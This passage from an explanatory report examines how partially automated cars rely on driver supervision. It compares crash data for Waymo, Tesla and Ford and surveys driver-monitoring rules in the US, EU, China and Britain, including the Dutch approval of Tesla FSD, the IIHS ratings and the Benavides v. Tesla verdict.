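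The newest evidence is that Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, the Cybercab, had eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). We can't tell whether that is a bad record or a decent one without knowing the mileage and the severity of the crashes. Severity matters because reported crashes can be very minor. In 41% of the crashes that Waymo reports, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph. NHTSA opened an investigation of the Cybercab in September 2026, according to Insider Monkey's *Tesla (TSLA)'s Driverless Cybercab Draws a Federal Safety Probe*. The investigation may reveal little about crash rates, because the headline of Techdirt's *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (2026) suggests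 that it is about compliance with safety standards.

### Can owners of other cars stop watching too?

Waymo's record shows that a capable automated car can be safe in its operating area without anyone inside paying attention. A supervised car's low crash rate may depend on its driver, so Waymo's record doesn't show that drivers of partly automated cars can stop watching.

There is no evidence in the available figures that supervised cars are as safe as unsupervised ones. Off highways, Teslas using Full Self-Driving with a driver supervising had about 0.34 major collisions per million miles in 2025. Waymo's cars, with nobody supervising, had crashes that set off their own airbags 0.05 times per million miles. The two companies drive in different places and count slightly different events, so the sevenfold difference is only a rough guide.

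A Waymo must also be built to detect and handle problems itself, because no driver will. By contrast, Uber's engineers limited automatic braking in the Tempe car because they expected the operator to act, and Ford relied on BlueCruise drivers to notice stopped cars at highway speed. In designs like these, safe braking depends partly on the driver's attention, so the car is less safe when the driver stops watching.

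## What do governments and safety raters require?

The European Union now requires every new car to warn a distracted driver. The United States has no federal standard for how well a car must monitor its driver, even when the car steers itself. Existing rules are based mostly on evidence about where drivers look, because there is little evidence about crashes.

| Place | Rule | Date |
|---|---|---|
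| United States | No federal performance standard for driver monitoring | NTSB recommended requirements in 2026 |
| European Union, all new cars | Warning for long looks away from the road | July 2026 |
| Countries applying UN Regulation 171 | Checks on the driver and escalating alerts during partial automation | September 2024 |
| China | Checks on hands and gaze during partial automation | Draft in 2025, with a planned start in January 2027 |
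| Britain | Driver stays responsible unless the government has authorized the car as self-driving | Law passed in 2024, with full operation planned for 2027 |

### The United States: recommendations without a standard

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA looks for defects after the cars are on sale. It can press for a recall, as it did with Autopilot in 2023, but without a standard for driver monitoring it has to build each case from past crashes. In 2021 Congress told the Transportation Department to study whether driver monitoring reduces distraction and complacency, and to write rules if the research supported them, but no such rule is in force.

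The NTSB can only recommend changes. After the two BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring in all new cars with partial automation. The monitoring would have to add up short glances away from the road, which Ford's system did not do in San Antonio. It would also have to distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held up in front of the road, which Ford's system probably failed to do in Philadelphia. The NTSB wants alerts timed to keep glances away from the road short, but it does not specify a limit in seconds.

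It also asked the Transportation Department for guidelines that include a maximum speed for each system, based on everything the car can do. Such a limit would matter for a car that steers itself at 75 mph but can't reliably brake for a stopped vehicle at that speed. It asked Ford to make BlueCruise run only when automatic emergency braking is on, and to limit how far above the speed limit drivers can set the car's speed. The requests to Ford cover new vehicles, so Ford could satisfy them without changing cars it has already sold.

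The letters, dated April 14, asked for replies within 90 days. Neither NHTSA nor Ford appears to have published one.

In 2017, the NTSB asked NHTSA to make carmakers report crashes and the miles driven with automation on. The 2026 letter closes that request as "unacceptable action" and replaces it with requests for automatic crash notification and better data recorders, neither of which mentions mileage. If NHTSA adopted all of the new recommendations, investigators would learn much more about each crash, but outsiders still couldn't calculate a crash rate.

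NHTSA also has open investigations of Full Self-Driving. *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised*, from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, lists one into cars running red lights and another into the system's failure to warn drivers when its cameras can't see well. Both are mainly about the car's mistakes, but the second also affects supervision, since a driver who gets no warning has less reason to look up. The public may learn little from the evidence, because in March 2026 Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold marked parts of its data on eight incidents (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2026).

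### Europe: a warning in every new car

The EU has required a distraction warning in new car models since July 2024 and in every new car sold since July 7, 2026. Above 50 km/h, the car must warn a driver who looks down for more than 3.5 seconds, for instance at a phone in the lap. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is six seconds.

The rule applies during manual driving too, so drivers have less reason to switch off the automation before sending a text. But drivers can turn off the warning until they next start the car, and repeated short glances like those in San Antonio never reach the limit.

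Carmakers could sell older models without the warning until July 2026, so some models will have nearly identical cars built with and without it. Insurers could measure the warning's effect on crashes in ordinary driving by comparing claims for the two versions, as HLDI did with other safety features. The comparison would be less informative about partial automation, which is on for only a small part of most cars' mileage.

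UN Regulation 171 covers partial automation and treats the driver as responsible throughout, unlike Regulation 157, which lets the driver look away until a takeover request. Under Regulation 171, the car must check that the driver is engaged, escalate its alerts if the driver isn't, and stop if the driver doesn't respond. The United States and China do not apply Regulation 171.

### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

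Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) lets drivers take their hands off the wheel in towns as well as on highways, which goes beyond what Regulation 171 allowed. EU law permits an exception for new technology that is at least as safe as the existing rules require. One country can approve the technology for its own roads and then ask the rest of the EU to accept it. In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, did this for Tesla after more than 18 months of assessment.

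Dutch drivers must complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before they can switch the system on, according to Popa. They remain responsible for driving. RDW explains that sensors check whether their eyes are on the road and their hands are free to take the wheel. The system temporarily locks out a driver who keeps failing these checks. Reading a newspaper, for example, is neither permitted nor possible, according to RDW.

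The evidence on driver monitoring does not fully support that last claim. American owners have defeated Tesla's camera with photographs and sunglasses, and Ford's camera probably recorded a driver who was looking at a phone as watching the road. RDW says the European and American versions of Tesla's software are not comparable, so the European one may be harder to defeat, but RDW has not published tests that would show this.

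According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW made more than 1,000 test runs and spent over 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads before making its decision. It also compared data from European test cars using the system with data from recent Teslas without it. The test cars had driven 1.8 million kilometers with the system on.

A distance of 1.8 million kilometers is too short to compare rates of serious crashes. Manually driven Teslas in North America would have had about 0.4 major collisions on average over that distance on a similar mix of roads. RDW could have compared more frequent events, such as hard braking or minor collisions, but these are weaker evidence about serious crashes.

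RDW first wrote that "continuous strict monitoring of the driver" made Tesla's system safer than other driver assistance systems. After a debate in the Dutch parliament in June, RDW wrote that the system was at least as safe as the others. This weaker claim is closer to the legal requirement, but both claims are based on the assumption that monitoring the driver prevents crashes.

By then, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometers with the approval in place, "without any relevant incidents". RDW doesn't define a relevant incident or say how many of those kilometers the cars drove with the system on. If the cars had no major collisions with the system on, the record is mildly encouraging. At Tesla's North American rate, they would have about three major collisions over 24 million kilometers with the system on, and about a 5% chance of having none. RDW has told Tesla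 to report monthly instead of annually, so it should learn of problems sooner.

### A confidential safety file

Reuters reported in June that Tesla had sent RDW and other regulators its inflated safety comparison with the average American car (*Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators*, 2026). The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*, 2026). RDW denied being misled and said it had checked the data it used and done its own tests.

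Outsiders can't check whether that answer is right. Jalopnik's *Dutch Regulators Keep FSD Data Secret On Tesla's Request* (2026), quoting Reuters, reports that Tesla had pressed RDW since late 2024 to keep the safety review secret. RDW told Reuters that publishing the details would reveal commercial secrets. A Chinese summary of the same investigation, IT之家's *特斯拉施压，欧洲监管机构对FSD安全测评数据保密* (2026), adds that RDW says it made this decision independently, and that six other European regulators also refuse to release test data. Oliver Carsten, a professor of transport safety at the University of Leeds, argued that the tests and analysis should be public.

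Carmakers have a fair claim to keep their software private, but they seem to have less reason to withhold from the public how long a driver could look away before an alert, or how often test drivers had to prevent a crash. Those figures would help researchers estimate how much the system depends on its driver.

Other countries have mostly accepted the Dutch work instead of repeating it. Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia had done so by September, and in October Latvia became the tenth country to allow the system. Finland followed on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026). Most of these approvals rest on one confidential file, so they are not eleven independent judgments that the system is safe.

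The main public concessions since September concern the system's name and speed. Germany offered its support if Tesla renamed the system and limited how far it could exceed the speed limit, according to IT之家's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026). *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in November RDW approved cutting the maximum margin from 50% to 10%. The margin also resets to zero each time the car starts.

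The lower speed could help a supervising driver more than a small change in the alerts would. Suppose an obstacle comes into view 60 meters ahead in a 50 km/h zone, and the car can brake at 8 meters per second squared. At 75 km/h, the driver has 1.6 seconds to notice it and start braking, compared with 3.0 seconds at 55 km/h.

EU-wide approval of Tesla's self-driving technology needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The meeting expected to consider it has moved to December 15, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). Jakobi (2026) reported in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes first.

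The vote would affect other carmakers too. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* points out that, if the exception passes, the Commission must propose matching changes to Regulation 171. A decision about one company's product would become the starting point for a general rule on hands-free driving in towns. ETSC objects that the committee meets in private and gives outside groups no formal chance to comment.

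Europe would also find it harder to learn from failures. It has no equivalent of the NTSB for road crashes, according to ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026). Without the NTSB's reconstruction, few people would know how BlueCruise's camera probably failed in Philadelphia.

### China and Britain

In September 2025, China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for "combined driver assistance", its term for partial automation. The systems would have to check both the driver's hands and gaze, escalate their warnings, and become unavailable to drivers who repeatedly ignored them. The ministry planned for the standard to take effect on January 1, 2027.

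The draft followed a crash in March 2025 in which a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on a highway and three students died. By Xiaomi's account, the car had prompted the driver to hold the wheel about eight minutes before the crash. It warned of the obstacle only a few seconds before impact, and the driver took over about a second after the warning. A stricter attention check could have helped only if the driver would have noticed the danger before the car detected it. The draft also sets tests of how well the car itself handles hazards, which would address the car's part in such crashes.

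Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses attention to decide who is legally driving. It says a car drives autonomously only if its equipment is in control and nobody is monitoring the car or the road in order to intervene immediately. If the government authorizes a car as self-driving, the person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and can't be prosecuted for how the car drives. A company is responsible for the driving instead. The user-in-charge still has duties, such as insuring the car, and must take over when the car gives proper notice.

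Anyone who has to watch the road gets none of this protection, however well the car drives. The Act therefore does not let a company call a car self-driving while relying on its owner to catch its mistakes. It also restricts marketing that could make people think a car needs no supervision. Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026) describes a survey in which two-thirds of transport specialists thought advertising overstated what driver assistance can do. The survey records opinions and was paid for by a brake maker, but the track experiments also suggest that mistaken expectations can cause crashes.

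### What the IIHS ratings test

In the United States, insurers run the most detailed public test of driver monitoring. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) describes how its engineers misuse each system and record what the car does. They cover the camera, look down, and hold a foam block the size of a phone.

| Area | What a system must do | Systems that met every requirement |
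|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Notice a blocked camera, a hidden face, a downward look, and hands that are busy or off the wheel | None of 14 |
| Attention reminders | Give two kinds of alert within 10 seconds, then add a third or start slowing before 20 | Lexus Teammate, two Ford systems, GM Super Cruise |
| Emergency procedures | Start slowing within 35 seconds, call for help and stay off for the rest of the drive | GM Super Cruise |
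| Safety features | Run only with seat belts fastened and with automatic braking and lane departure prevention on | Nissan ProPILOT Assist 2.0, Lexus Teammate, GM Super Cruise |

IIHS also checks whether systems keep drivers involved, for instance by having them confirm lane changes and letting them steer within the lane without switching the system off. Systems generally did better on this than in the other areas. Overall, Lexus Teammate scored "acceptable", two systems scored "marginal" and 11 scored "poor".

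The two BlueCruise crashes show that such a rating can reveal some weaknesses in driver monitoring but miss others. Nine days after the Philadelphia crash, IIHS published results for the same model, the Mustang Mach-E. Ford's system failed to notice when the test driver's hands were busy with the foam block, a weakness that a driver holding a phone could exploit. Ford met every requirement for attention reminders, but the San Antonio driver crashed eight seconds after a reminder. The published tests involve continuous inattention, whereas he kept glancing back at the road.

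The time limits are also generous. A car at 70 mph travels more than 300 meters in the ten seconds that IIHS allows before the first full alert, and about 110 meters in the EU's limit of 3.5 seconds. IIHS may have chosen limits that good existing systems could meet, since it says it wants to get carmakers to improve and it noted that in each area, at least one system did well.

Some of these scores are already out of date, because IIHS tested Tesla software from before the December 2023 recall. IIHS said from the start that it might adjust the ratings in response to software updates.

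A good safeguard rating isn't yet evidence of fewer crashes. IIHS has such evidence for some of its older ratings. In 2011 it reported that drivers of cars rated "good" in its side-impact test were 70% less likely to die in a driver-side crash than drivers of cars rated "poor". A similar comparison for safeguards would require crash and mileage data with each system on, and enough highly rated systems to compare, but the first round of ratings had none in the top category.

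### Does the requirement protect people or move the blame?

When a car that requires driver supervision crashes, its maker can use the driver's written duty to watch the road as a defense. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this danger after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", a person absorbs the blame for the failure of a system they had limited control over, which protects the system and the company behind it.

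The Uber crash in Tempe fits this description fairly well. The operator was partly at fault, but Uber bore little of the legal blame. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable, although the NTSB also faulted its oversight. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Elish's idea is about who gets blamed after a failure. It doesn't show that attention requirements fail to prevent crashes, and a requirement can both shift blame to the driver and make crashes less likely. One useful sign that it does more than shift blame is whether the company enforces it. A camera that detects phone use costs money but might save someone, while a line in a manual costs almost nothing and mainly helps the company in court.

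Liability affects whether a carmaker will spend money on better driver monitoring. If better monitoring costs $150 per car and prevents $300 of crash damage, it is worth installing. But a carmaker that pays for only a third of the damage saves $100, so it loses $50 per car. If drivers are liable for all the damage, the carmaker saves nothing. These numbers are invented, and carmakers also care about their reputations and the risk of recalls, but their incentive weakens as drivers bear more of the liability.

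The most important American test case so far is *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in a Model S in Florida when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

On August 1, 2025, a jury returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025). The jury held Tesla 33% responsible, which came to about $43 million in compensation, and added $200 million in punitive damages, according to a Chinese news report, 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). So the jurors put most of the blame on the driver but did not accept that his duty to watch the road cleared the company.

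Tesla replied that McGee had been speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and that no car built in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It also pointed out that he had accepted responsibility. This is a serious argument about whether the car could have stopped, but a weaker answer to the complaint that Autopilot let an inattentive driver use it on a road with cross traffic, where Tesla's manual advised against using it.

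Tesla asked the trial judge to throw out the verdict and then appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) still listed the case as pending. In July 2026, Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama's and Georgia's, asked the appeals court to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). If that means three times Tesla's share of the compensation, the total would fall to about $170 million. The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, argued that Tesla deserved no punishment because the jury had found the driver primarily responsible (Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026)).

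The Chamber and other business groups object that the verdict would create a legal duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Carmakers need to know in advance what the law requires, and a jury that judges a 2019 car years later gives them little guidance. But because there is no federal standard for driver monitoring, the industry standard is whatever carmakers have chosen to install. If courts hold carmakers only to that standard, a company whose monitoring is as weak as its competitors' has little to fear from a lawsuit.
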